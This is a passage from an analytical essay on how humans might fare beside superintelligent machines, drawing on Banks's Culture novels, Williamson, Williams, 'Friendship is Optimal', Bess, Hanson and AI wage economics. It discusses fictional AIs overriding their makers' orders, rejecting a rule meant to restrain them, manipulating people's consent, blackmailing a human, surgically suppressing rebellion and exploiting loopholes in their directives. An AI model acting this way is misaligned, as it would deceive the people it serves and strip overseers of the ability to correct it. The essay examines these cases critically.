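Anyone in the Culture may call a vote on any issue, and everyone it would affect, human or machine, has one vote. A hub or another machine usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers, under a rule that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. Passengers on a ship have less say. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

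Humans and Minds get one vote each, so humans, who greatly outnumber Minds, could outvote them. But the debate before a vote takes place mostly on an information network that the Minds help to run, and a Mind could presumably argue either side better than any human. The Minds also invented the Culture's language, Marain. In an interview for Roberts's doctorate (Roberts 2014), Banks said that Marain encourages people to think rationally and even humanely, and so is "not really culturally neutral at all". Jacobs points out that in *The Player of Games*, a drone notices the personality of the hero, Gurgeh, changing when he spends most of his time speaking another language.

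The most important vote in the Culture's history came just before its war with the Idirans, a religious empire bent on conquest. The war caused 851.4 billion casualties, by the count Heath takes from the novel. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those in the minority declared themselves neutral and became the Peace faction, and many never rejoined because the majority would not renounce force in future. The vote was a real choice, since the losers could refuse to take part. It is less clear how much of the choice was human, because Banks does not explain what happened when a ship wanted to fight and its passengers did not.

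In *Consider Phlebas*, a few people called "Referers" have a more direct influence, because their intuition is so good that the Minds consult them. When a reader asked why they disappeared from the later books, Banks replied, in SFX's *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, that they were one of his weaker inventions and that it was silly to suppose the Minds couldn't do this for themselves after thousands of years of AI. Within the story, he explained, the Minds had improved and the Referers were "no longer required". He was probably right to drop them, but without them the Minds no longer need human judgement for anything.

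Humans also serve as agents of Contact, the section of the Culture that deals with other civilizations, and of its secret service, Special Circumstances. Gurgeh travels to the Empire of Azad, where a person's rank depends on success at an enormously complicated game. He beats the emperor at it and the empire collapses. Few humans in these stories do anything so momentous, and Gurgeh plays brilliantly, but the Minds have chosen his opponent and the stakes. He takes the job because a drone is blackmailing him over cheating in an earlier game, and the end of the novel reveals that the drone had been working for Special Circumstances.

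In *Excession* humans matter even less. An unexplained black sphere appears in space, and a group of Minds uses it to tempt the Affront, a species known for its cruelty, into an act of aggression that would justify a war against them. The Minds believe such a war is morally necessary, but they do not put it to a vote. A huge ship, the Sleeper Service, agrees to help only if a man meets the lover who left him forty years earlier, because the ship blames itself for their separation. Their reunion has no bearing on the war. Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie, who observed that the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads.

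UnHerd (2019) calls the Culture's humans "bit-players". They run their own lives more freely than almost anyone alive today, but the Minds can start a war without telling them. The humans are disempowered by the usual test of influence over a collective future.

### Ways of leaving

A citizen who dislikes the Culture can join another civilization. The emigrant loses access to Culture technology, and Contact supervises the move to prevent anyone from posing as a god on a less advanced planet. In the novella *The State of the Art* (1989), a visitor to Earth called Linter decides to stay. His ship thinks this is a mistake. Leach quotes the ship's explanation that it did as he asked when it "couldn't reasonably decide he was mad". The ship respects his choice, but he is free to make it only if the ship considers him sane.

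Whole communities can break away, as the Peace faction did. People try to become more like the Minds much less often, though nobody stops them. Banks mentions earlier ages in which humans merged with machines or lived mostly in simulations, but by the time of the novels people have lost interest. He told Conyers that machines would always be better at such things, so humans might as well "concentrate on being human". In a later interview with the book magazine Kirkus, he attributed much of the real-world enthusiasm for enhancement to egotism, though he was prepared to be proved wrong. The lack of interest in the Culture also helps Banks as a novelist, because he needs recognizable characters.

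The most drastic way out is Subliming, in which a person or a whole civilization leaves the physical universe for hidden dimensions. In SFX's *From The Archives*, Banks said that those who Sublime keep no link back to reality. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) follows the Gzilt, a people about to Sublime together. The Culture could Sublime too but stays behind to improve the galaxy, and Banks told Roberts that leaving is ultimately a selfish act. He told SFX, though, that the Culture would eventually go and leave others like itself behind.

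Subliming takes the most advanced minds out of the story, roughly as the Transcend did for Vinge. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay called it a "literary dodge" that avoids the question of what happens when minds keep improving themselves. Another concluded that if everyone who wants to become something greater can leave, those who remain will be the ones who like being human. If so, the contentment of the Culture's citizens is only weak evidence that humans in general would be content there.

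### Who gets to be the main character

Yudkowsky's main objection to the Culture is the presence of the Minds. He also complains that its games are difficult but nothing in a player's life depends on them, that people who want something ask a Mind for it, and that people grow no more intelligent in four hundred years.

Yudkowsky compares the Culture's Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children go to war against a witch, but Aslan defeats her, and Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense without him. He sees the same fault in the Culture, where the Minds can do every important deed better than the people can. He writes that the Minds do not need the humans, while "the humans need to be needed". He asks readers to imagine the same health, wealth and freedom with no Minds nearby, and expects many to prefer it.

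Yudkowsky would begin with a superintelligence that has no consciousness, because creating a new kind of conscious being cannot be undone. Existing humans could then become more intelligent at a comfortable pace and decide whether to create Minds. Where ordinary people do live alongside superintelligences, he wants either the superintelligences to stay off the people's "playing field" or the people to have emotions that do not make them feel overshadowed.

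One reader objected that somebody would always want to rise faster than everyone else. The first person to become a Mind would then overshadow the rest as a machine would, unless a rule held the fastest back for the sake of the slowest. Another argued that humans need the Minds to protect them from ambitious humans, who have wrecked many earlier societies. This is a good reason to want a guardian, but Yudkowsky's unconscious machine might also do that job.

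Yudkowsky's proposal has a more serious weakness. If a machine will cure any disease on request, a human doctor is unnecessary whether or not the machine is conscious. The machine would also have to refuse to help if people were to get their important deeds back. Yudkowsky seems to accept this in part, since he complains that the Minds never tell people to work things out for themselves. That would be good advice for someone stuck on a chess problem, but it would be cruel to say it to a patient.

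Banks did not think people would miss much. He told CNN that the struggle for existence is mostly "a bit of a grind" and that he would happily give it up. This is a fair answer to anyone who values hardship for its own sake, but not to Yudkowsky, who wants people's choices to make a difference, which they could do without anybody going hungry.

### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts from the same difficulty but does not attribute it to superintelligent persons. Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology is about as advanced as it can be and society is well governed, and distinguishes two ways people might become redundant there. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study, choose furniture and bring up their children. In "deep redundancy", many of those reasons disappear too,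 because a drug keeps people fit, a machine can choose furniture to suit them better than they can, and a robot may be a better parent.

The Culture is close to deep redundancy. It has also gone some way towards what Bostrom calls plasticity, the power to reshape one's own mind and body at will. For example, a citizen with drug glands can enjoy herself without doing anything enjoyable.

Bostrom thinks that much of value would survive, including pleasure and rich experiences such as the appreciation of beauty. People could also still do things for their own sake. Purpose is harder to preserve, and he separates artificial purposes from natural ones. An artificial purpose is a goal that someone adopts to have something to aim at. A golfer wants to finish the course in few strokes, and no machine can do it for her because the goal includes playing the shots herself. A natural purpose is one that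 a person didn't invent for this reason. Some natural purposes might survive because other people care who does something. For example, a friend might want a song from you in particular, and a better song from a machine wouldn't satisfy that wish.

Heath would not accept golf as a source of meaning, because he argues that hobbies are optional and nothing would change if you stopped. Bostrom suggests that people could use technology to give themselves a stronger desire to reach their goals. The Culture's most absorbing simulated games already do something similar, since their players can forget that the real world exists. But if players have to forget this before the game seems important, that perhaps supports Heath's argument.

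Purposes that come from other people are more promising, and an episode in *Look to Windward* (2000) supports Bostrom here. A visiting composer, Ziller, is to present a new work in a stadium on an Orbital. Anyone can experience the concert in a perfect simulation, but people want so badly to attend in person that they trade favours for tickets. Jacobs relates that some invite people they can't stand to dinner, and others agree to go camping. He takes this as a sign that no society can abolish scarcity. It also suggests that people still value things a Mind cannot supply in unlimited amounts, such as seats at a live concert.

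Bostrom's answer meets Yudkowsky's objection only partly. It shows that a good life needs less purpose than Yudkowsky supposes, and that some real purposes could survive in the company of Minds. But it does not give people back the large deeds. A singer whose friend wants a song still has no say in whether the Culture goes to war. Bostrom's answer might satisfy people who want their family and friends to need them, but it would not satisfy those who want to help decide what becomes of their species.

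### Good works and their victims

An appendix to *Consider Phlebas* names "the urge not to feel useless" as the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within. The Culture therefore helps less fortunate civilizations through Contact, sometimes without asking them. Most citizens take no part, but Contact's good works let them feel useful vicariously.

Yudkowsky calls this an unstable moral position. Life in the Culture is either worth living for itself or needs to change, and rescue work ends when nobody is left to rescue. The Minds could also do the work faster without human agents.

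Heath explains why such a society would still spread. Cultures once competed partly through their institutions, because a well-organized society grew rich and won wars. Once technology solves those practical problems for everybody, the culture best at gaining converts wins. The Culture attracts outsiders with pleasure and freedom, and its citizens look for meaning in converting others. Heath compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, and thinks Banks tricks his readers into siding with them.

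Banks denied that Contact tries to turn other peoples into "miniature versions of the Culture", but his novels fit Heath's view better. Contact supports factions that share its values and opposes those who deny that machines can be persons. A character in *Use of Weapons* (1990) suspects the Culture believes machines should run every civilization. One of Heath's readers replied that all societies try to spread, so the comparison with the Borg proves little. The reader may be right, but this doesn't answer Heath's more damaging claim that the Culture's people depend on others being worse off for their sense of purpose.

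People outside the Culture are also weaker minds living alongside superintelligence, and they have much less protection than its citizens. In the backstory of *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encourages reform among the Chelgrians, a people with a strict caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs asks why the Minds did not foresee it. He suspects that they are good at predicting people who speak their language and use their drugs, but much worse at predicting anyone else.

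Banks told Roberts that the war was the Culture "getting it wrong". The Minds admitted the mistake, felt terrible about it and added it to the statistics that guide later interventions, which is more than most empires have done. But the Minds that decide to intervene can also overwhelm any critic with statistics, and it is hard to see how a Chelgrian could check them. Jacobs also points to a scene at the end of the novel in which a Culture weapon tortures a Chelgrian to death with no witnesses. Banks told SFX that he did not accept that anyone ever has to do bad things to achieve good ones, and that he wished the Culture lived up to that principle better.

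### Minds written to be good

An obvious objection is that life with the Minds goes well only because Banks made them kind. Some other authors bind their guardians with a fixed rule, but Banks relies on the Minds' own good character. He answered "If we're lucky" when an interviewer asked him whether real gods would be like this.

The novels offer a reason for the luck. According to *Look to Windward*, AIs reflect the character of the civilization that built them, and no sensible builder would create a far more intelligent being that hated its creator. In Fetlińska's summary, when various civilizations tried to make "perfect" AIs with none of their makers' values, the AIs Sublimed almost as soon as they existed. The AIs that stay are therefore those with some attachment to the world and the people in it.

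This is ingenious, but it assumes that builders can give a machine the character they intend. Banks allows that a few Culture AIs turn out badly, and that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us. He also never wrote the history of how the Culture's humans came to leave so much power to machines, which leaves out the most dangerous period, when the machines were new and nobody could know whether they were kind. He didn't think people like us could simply copy the result. He told Roberts that humans would probably have to change their own genes first, to become less aggressive and less hostile to strangers.

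The story of the perfect AIs also depends on Subliming. In Banks's galaxy, a superintelligence that does not care about people can leave the universe for a better existence, and its share of matter and energy goes to those who stay. Nobody knows of any such exit from our universe. A superintelligence here that was indifferent to humans would have to stay, and it might want the materials they depend on.

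## Guardians that follow a fixed rule: three stories and a historian's sketch

The Culture's Minds look after people because they enjoy their company. In three well-known stories, by Jack Williamson, Roger Williams and a writer who calls himself Iceman, a powerful machine looks after people because its builder made that its duty. Of the six reasons for survival, this is the closest to care, but the machine attends only to what the wording of its duty covers. The historian Michael Bess has sketched an arrangement in which the machines' duty is instead to obey.

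### Protection before obedience

Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) introduces slim black robots called humanoids. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". A single brain on a distant planet controls them all. Underhill, who sells clumsier robots in a small town, finds on his walk home that the humanoids have opened a shop.

They take over the town through ordinary business. Every home gets a free trial, and owners sign over their property in exchange for service. The humanoids deposit a large sum at Underhill's bank, which then refuses him another loan. One of his salesmen quits because his humanoid tells him he no longer has to work. A humanoid tells Underhill that he may consult a lawyer but has "no choice, really". When he says he would rather support his own family and take care of himself, it answers that the Prime Directive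 makes this impossible.

The humanoids then take away personal freedom. Underhill drives through a stop light, and the humanoid that pulls him over explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Once the humanoids supervise everyone completely, the town will need no police. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a later edition, describes a life in which anything dangerous, exciting or new is forbidden. Tegmark's zookeeper lets people lament their fate, but the humanoids, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, operate on the brains of people who find this life frustrating, and remove both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled.

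Williamson wrote the story soon after the atomic bombing of Japan. azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch* quotes his concern that inventions developed "with the best intentions" might prove disastrous in the long run.

The directive requires the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them, but doesn't rank the two duties. They obey when little is at stake. Underhill orders one out of his office and it leaves, but that evening another opens the kitchen door for him at his own house and reaches for his hat.

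Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics do rank the duties. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the First Law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Roger Williams built his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994, published in 2002) around these laws. In chapter 2, a programmer named Lawrence gives them to a computer called Prime Intellect. When a gunman fires at Lawrence in a television studio, the computer refuses to let him go back on stage. He orders it to let him, and it replies that it cannot. Lawrence is annoyed but proud, because the machine has put his safety above his orders, as he designed it to. He does not yet see that it could overrule him on much larger matters for the same reason.

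### From one patient to everyone

Prime Intellect discovers a loophole in physics that lets it move and alter matter at a distance. While exploring, it finds Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and has widespread cancer, dying of a morphine overdose in a hospital. The First Law forbids it to let her die through inaction, so it squeezes her heart in time with a nurse's heartbeat, deletes the morphine molecule by molecule and removes the tumours.

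Caroline is still frail, and it does not know why. To find out, it copies its own circuits into a block of silicon nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine and reads a medical encyclopaedia. It learns that she is frail because she is old, and that the same thing will happen to every human being unless something stops it. By then it has also replaced every radioactive atom on the planet to disarm the world's nuclear weapons.

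Each step follows reasonably from the one before, and the steps depend mostly on the words "through inaction." A computer with no arms can hardly break that part of the law because it can do so little, but once it can reach any atom on Earth, the same words make it responsible for every death.

Lawrence tries to limit Prime Intellect by adding two rules. One makes altering a person without permission a serious violation, and the other forbids reading people's minds to predict what they will do. Prime Intellect accepts both, but the first does not stop it from treating Caroline without asking her, presumably because Lawrence has ranked that violation below causing a death. He then tries to forbid it to use technology on a person's surroundings without permission. It rejects this rule because it conflicts with a First Law duty it is already carrying out at the hospital. Lawrence could still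 try cutting the power, but he loves what he has made and cannot bring himself to do it.

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, according to the publisher's description on Barnes & Noble, the machine makes every human immortal and instantly grants every stated desire, and Caroline finds no meaning in the life it gives her. In his essay *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams explains her unhappiness by saying that people enjoy a task because completing it changes them. He had known card counters so skilled at blackjack that they could barely hide their boredom while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and Prime Intellect puts everyone in their position. According to the Transhumanism Wiki, Caroline eventually forces the machine to undo its work, and she and Lawrence find themselves young again on an Earth with no other people.

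### Consent on the machine's terms

Iceman's "Friendship is Optimal" (2012) is fan fiction about the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* page, a programmer called Hanna builds an AI, Celestia, to run an online game set in the cartoon's world. Celestia's only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". She invents uploading so that people can move into the game permanently, as ponies.

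Hanna's design is better than Lawrence's in two ways. Her AI has to satisfy people's values, which cover far more than safety or the wishes they express. It also needs a person's spoken or written consent before it can upload them or alter their mind, and it may not coerce anyone.

The weakness is in how consent and coercion are defined. Anyone who says the right words has consented, even if they are drunk or do not understand what will happen. Lars, who has grown rich from the game, seems far drunker than one beer would explain when he agrees. Arranging events so that people want to upload does not count as coercion. As workers leave for the game, essential jobs go undone, which gives everyone else another reason to go.

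Lars hates his first month as a pony. Celestia can change his mind so that he enjoys it, but only if he wants her to. When he learns this, he asks why she did not arrange for him to reach that conclusion himself, then realizes she just has. The humanoids get consent in a similar but cruder way, by collecting signatures on property forms for an outcome they have already settled.

The uploads live very well. They do not age or fall ill, each has surroundings and companions designed to suit them, and they can have boredom removed. Hundreds of millions of years later, few have tired of it. A commentary also called *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum for another fictional setting, calls these people "absurdly" lucky compared with others whose neighbours try to build a god. TV Tropes classifies the story as cosmic horror and notes that some readers miss the warning because the utopia is so attractive.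 Those readers may have a point, at least about the humans, since most people who fear superintelligence fear something much worse.

### Whose orders?

Bess (2018), in *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft of a book on dangerous technologies, imagines robots called Synthias that surpass humans in many kinds of thinking but remain obedient, so authorized people can always overrule them. Bess admits he has no idea how designers would combine so much autonomy with obedience. If they managed it, much would depend on who counts as authorized. In Williams's novel, a forerunner of Prime Intellect tells a reporter that it puts its owner's wishes above hers.

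Bess sets his first sketch in 2114, about thirty years into the rule of President Finwood and her Freedom Party, who invented the Synthias and kept control of them. The narrator, a retired Boeing engineer, is delighted with their rule and says he would take a bullet for Finwood if a Synthia didn't do it first. Everyone in the world has a comfortable income, education and health care are free, and a shield in space has reversed global warming. Critics may hold rallies and complain that there are no real elections, and the party listens politely but stays in power. The rulers are humans with superintelligent servants, as under Tegmark's "enslaved god", although Bess's title refers to a "superintelligent hegemon".

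Bess imagines two women, each a hundred years old, judging this society. One, from China, remembers the turmoil of the mid-twentieth century and might find the bargain acceptable. The other has spent her life in a democracy and would be revolted. He argues that everything depends on the character of the people in control, and that power need not corrupt them. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 to conquer the world, and Mikhail Gorbachev let the Soviet empire go. These examples are encouraging but only partly comparable. Either government would have needed a great deal of money and many soldiers to hold on to an empire, whereas a party with Synthias could rule with little of either for as long as it liked.

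In the second sketch, set in 2119, all humankind owns the Synthias and the United Nations acts as trustee. The narrator, Bruce, works for the UN agency that hunts for illegal superintelligence projects, and he relies on Synthias to find them. He has sat in Security Council meetings where the delegates hear the machines' proposals, debate them and conclude that they make sense. Laws, economic policy and military decisions all start with the Synthias. Humans keep all their formal powers but rarely have a good reason to use them. They are therefore largely disempowered, even though no machine has disobeyed anyone.

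Bruce is still much freer than Underhill. He once joined a commune without robots and left because he was bored. He now insists on making his own coffee, though he admits the household Synthia's tastes better. His wife tells him their problems are good ones to have.

### What a machine can check

In all three stories the machine follows a rule about something it can check, such as whether a person is injured, has voiced a wish or has spoken the words of consent. Each author cares about something harder to check. Early in Williamson's story, Underhill mends the screen on his kitchen door with a hammer, whistling as he works. A guardian that watches for injuries would count the risk to his thumb but not his pleasure in the job.

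Caroline's treatment shows the same thing on a small scale. When Prime Intellect removes the morphine, her pupils and breathing return to normal, but her pain comes back. The machine does not know about the pain because it has been comparing her body with a healthy nurse's.

A poor measure of welfare does less harm in a weak machine. Williams thinks the Three Laws might be adequate for a computer built to show that it can converse like a person, but not for one with godlike power. A safety inspector who cared only about accidents would be a nuisance, but people could appeal against him or have him replaced, whereas nobody can replace these guardians. The humanoids operate on people's brains to stop them rebelling, and Prime Intellect rejects the edit that would have restrained it. Celestia deletes Hanna's research from the internet and persuades programmers who might build a rival to upload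 their minds. Williams thinks Lawrence's real failure was building a machine that kept him from fixing what was wrong. This seems right, since hardly anyone writes a perfect rule at the first attempt.

Celestia fits the pattern less neatly because her drive refers to people's values. Her errors are mostly in how she defines consent and "human", and in her insistence on ponies. For comparison, Iceman includes a much worse AI, built by another programmer. Celestia destroys it just before it releases a plague that would fix every face in something like a smile.

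All three authors wanted a rule that would go wrong, so their stories are evidence of how rules can fail but not of how often they would.

### Would a cleverer machine know better?

A natural objection is that a superintelligence would understand Underhill's complaint and would not apply its directive so literally. A humanoid that can discuss bank loans with him can surely tell that he is miserable. Williams gives this objection some support. The reporter asks the early machine whether it would save a drowning murderer before Lawrence if the murderer were closer to shore. It says yes, but adds that in real life it would consider whether the man was likely to kill again and whether it could avoid having to choose.

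The objection is right about mistakes that come from ignorance. Prime Intellect overlooks Caroline's pain because it knows almost nothing about human bodies, and it could learn. In his essay, Williams wonders whether Caroline and Lawrence ever left the machine, and whether their hard life on an empty Earth is its latest attempt to make them happy. If so, he suggests, it has learned that it cannot rely entirely on "what people think they need".

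Celestia's failures have a different cause. She understands human morality and claims that her actions are ethical by human standards, but she cares only about satisfying values through friendship and ponies. She knows what people normally mean by consent and uses that knowledge to get around it. A tax lawyer does much the same when she works out what the legislature intended and then finds her client a way to avoid it, because understanding the intention does not give her a reason to follow it.

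*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* illustrates the difference between wanting something and knowing about it. If somebody altered your brain so that you valued the moon far more than justice, friendship or food, you would start making plans about the moon, even though you had learned nothing new about it. A machine could likewise know all about human wishes and still pursue something else.

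This answers the objection, but it does not show that a superintelligence must lack the right motive. The same article also considers giving an AI a strong attachment to the idea of "human flourishing". If builders could do that reliably, the machine would use its understanding to help people, and would correct a badly worded rule instead of exploiting it. The disagreement is then mainly about whether builders can choose what a machine wants, and neither the humanoids' fluency nor Celestia's cunning shows whether they can.

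Such a guardian would also be dangerous, because it might overrule people for the sake of what they really need. The humanoids already believe they know what makes people happy, and they use surgery to bring it about. If Williams's machine has staged Caroline's escape, it is deceiving her much as Tegmark's "protector god" deceives everyone. Literal rules can protect people from this. The last man on Earth in Iceman's story refuses to upload, and Celestia has to let him grow old and die as a human. A guardian free to interpret its instructions might have decided that he would be happier as a pony. People could reasonably want a machine that interprets "welfare" generously but still obeys them when they refuse something.

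### Minds outside the wording

The humanoids' directive protects "men" and does not mention animals or other machines. Asimov's laws have the same limit. When the reporter suggests that Williams's machine would die before it hurt a fly, the machine answers "Not a fly", though it would accept destruction to save a human. The laws also put the machine's own survival last, so the early models, which are also weaker minds, would have to switch themselves off if their owner told them to.

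This omission has its worst effects in Iceman's story. After the last human on Earth dies, Celestia turns the planet into computing hardware and kills everything that still lives there. She does the same throughout the galaxy and beyond, killing even intelligent species, because Hanna never thought to forbid it. One six-limbed species survives because its brains are similar enough to ours to meet her definition of "human", and she persuades its members to upload as well. The ponies she creates as companions for uploaded people also count as human, and they are content with their lives, though she designed them to suit somebody else.

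Bess describes the Synthias as eager to please but does not say whether they have feelings. If they do, the free and cooperative world of 2119 depends on a very large class of contented slaves. Bruce also wonders whether enhancement will split humanity into several species. If it does, any guardian whose rule protects "humans" would have to decide which of his descendants still count as human.

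## Living on property in an economy of faster minds: Hanson's uploads and Stross's Accelerando

Williamson's humanoids and Bess's Synthias provide for people because they were built with a duty to do so. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live comfortably beside faster minds that have no such duty, as long as they own enough property and the courts still protect it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he applies ordinary economics to a world full of uploads, or "ems". Humans in that world have almost nothing left to sell, so they rely on property, one of the six reasons for survival.

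### The age of em

An employer who needs ten thousand good lawyers could upload one excellent lawyer and copy her ten thousand times. Each copy costs little more than the computer it runs on. As long as a copy earns more than that, someone can profit by making another, and the new copies compete for the same work. Hanson therefore expects wages to fall until they roughly cover the cost of running an uploaded mind, or "em". His ems live in vast virtual cities, form clans with their own copies and rank one another by speed, since some think a thousand times faster than a human brain. The economy doubles in weeks or months.

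In a review, Bayesian Investor asks how close ems' wages would fall to their running costs, and suggests that Hanson has in mind wages about 50% above those costs. That margin would let ems save, whereas with a margin of 1% any mishap would ruin them.

Wages that only cover an em's electricity are too low to feed a human, so unmodified humans retire. In a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), they live far from the em cities, and most have "a comfortable retirement" funded by their investments in the em economy. An economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year, so even a modest portfolio that kept pace would make its owner rich. But people without investments would have no wages to live on.

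Caplan thought "marginalized" a bizarre word for such a life. In another Econlib post, he estimated that about 2% of the book deals with biological humans, and called their prospects very bright. After a conversation that Caplan describes on Econlib, he and Hanson nearly agreed on the facts. A small number of humans would live well while a vast number of machine minds worked for subsistence wages. Hanson counts the machine minds among our descendants, so he says that most of our descendants will be poor. If he is right to count them, the humans' comfortable retirement depends on the work of a very large number of poor people.

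Hanson expects ems to inherit human laws, banks and stock exchanges along with human minds. Retired people today own a great deal and could not defend it by force, yet younger people seldom rob them, partly because breaking the rules would endanger their own savings. Some ems would retire too, and might run slowly to save money, so a precedent for taking the assets of slow minds would also threaten them.

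He also suggests that the era might last only a year or two of human time, because so much would happen each month. A retired human would then need courts to protect her shares for only a couple of years. But an em running a thousand times faster than her would live through two thousand years in that time, and courts today don't enforce property deeds from ancient Rome.

Something else would follow the ems, perhaps AIs that do not copy human brains. A fast em is still a human mind, an example of what Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Compared with a full superintelligence, ems would be weaker minds too, and those that had earned little more than their running costs might own less than the humans they had replaced.

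### What trade can promise

Perhaps humans would not have to retire. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to make a thing. Suppose an AI and a human can each make two goods, X and Y.

| | X per hour | Y per hour | What one X costs |
|---|---|---|---|
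| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 Y |
| Human | 1 | 4 | 4 Y |

The AI is 100 times better at making X and 25 times better at making Y. But the human gives up only a quarter of an X for each Y she makes, while the AI gives up a whole X, so the human has the comparative advantage in Y. Any price between one and four Y for an X leaves both better off. At two Y for one X, she works for an hour, makes 4 Y and sells them for 2 X, which is twice what she could have made in that hour. The AI spends 72 seconds making the 2 X and saves the 144 seconds it would have needed to make 4 Y.

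This is a real gain, but it limits her wage, because nobody will pay more for an hour of her work than 144 seconds of the AI's time costs. If the AI costs ten dollars an hour to run, she can earn at most 40 cents an hour, and if better chips cut the cost to one dollar, at most four cents. A shortage of AIs won't help her for long, because anyone with a spare computer can start another copy.

She could refuse to trade and live on what she makes for herself, if Y is a food like potatoes. But she would need a field to grow them in, and she may have to outbid someone who wants to cover it with solar panels. Comparative advantage guarantees that an employer would hire her at some wage but, as Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out, not that the wage will buy enough food.

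Horses have already lost most of their work to machines. According to *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) by the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the first railways, because horses still hauled goods to and from the stations. The internal combustion engine then took over that work too, and by 1924 fewer than two million remained. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have covered its feed.

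Machines raised the demand for horses until a machine came along that could replace them, so the fact that machines have raised wages for two centuries is less reassuring than usually assumed. Ricardo gave up the view that machinery must benefit workers. According to the economist Paul Krugman, Ricardo came to see that a technology that strongly favours capital can lower wages even while it raises total output.

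Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people can own property, so those who lose their jobs to machines could live on shares in the companies that make them.

### How low would wages fall?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents a careful model with a fairly cheerful conclusion about wages and a bleak one about how much human work would matter to the economy. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person does, including physical work and therapy, with a finite amount of computing. He also assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as producing energy or food does. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary.

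In the model, AGI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If AIs did only half of the bottleneck work and left the other half to humans, the human half would soon hold everything back, because computing keeps growing and the number of humans does not. A growing economy would therefore put computing into that half as well.

If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes A × (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker earns A times the computing it would take to replace her at the most demanding job she can do. Work that AIs leave to humans pays less than this, because somebody would automate it if it paid more.

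Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the computers we might eventually build could perform 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ each, ten billion workers would together perform 10²⁸, or about one part in 10²⁶ of what the computers could. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

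A tiny share of an enormous income can still be a good wage, and Restrepo argues that total wages would end up higher than before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If workers in a competitive economy gain nothing by setting up such a zone, they must already be producing at least as much outside it. Some workers may still suffer during the transition. When better software makes automation possible, wages in an occupation can drop suddenly once AI can do every task in it.

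Restrepo acknowledges an exception to the argument about the zone. If production also needs something scarce, such as land, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it. He thinks the danger is limited because AI will also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds, wages and rents combined would rise, since people own the land as well as their labour. That is true of people as a group, but a tenant gains nothing when her landlord charges more rent.

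Epoch AI builds its case on this exception. If AI workers, machines and land all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same. But land does not double, so each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. Better technology can make up for this for a long time, but not forever, because even 1% annual productivity growth would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below subsistence because workers starve, and the resulting shortage of workers pushes wages back up. With AI workers, the floor is the price of an AI's energy, which may be much less than the price of a person's food.

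The article offers a guess that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. Its model supports the prediction of a fall in wages better than it supports the dates. In the model's simplest form, if land has a weight of 5% in production, a millionfold increase in both AI workers and machines would only halve wages, even with no progress in technology. A quick collapse would require a shortage of something else, such as factories and railways, which take longer to build than AIs take to copy. The long-run argument seems sound, and Restrepo's argument does not contradict it, because he assumes that nothing essential stays scarce.

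### Owners and everyone else

None of this has to make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages could collapse while most people become vastly better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. All three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an incentive to be optimistic. Their argument also depends on who owns the investments.

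The Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel take up that problem in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth naturally concentrates among fewer and fewer people. They think he was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich bought more hammers, the return on hammers fell and wages rose. Once robots can swing the hammers, this correction stops, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

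In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%. Many families have most of their wealth in a house, which contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The coefficient for American income is now 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Since the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments, it would probably keep rising.

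Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines for workers who lack them. A family that spent its capital could never earn it back. The comfortable retirement Hanson describes would be open only to people who owned shares when the change came, and everyone else would depend on relatives, charity or the state.

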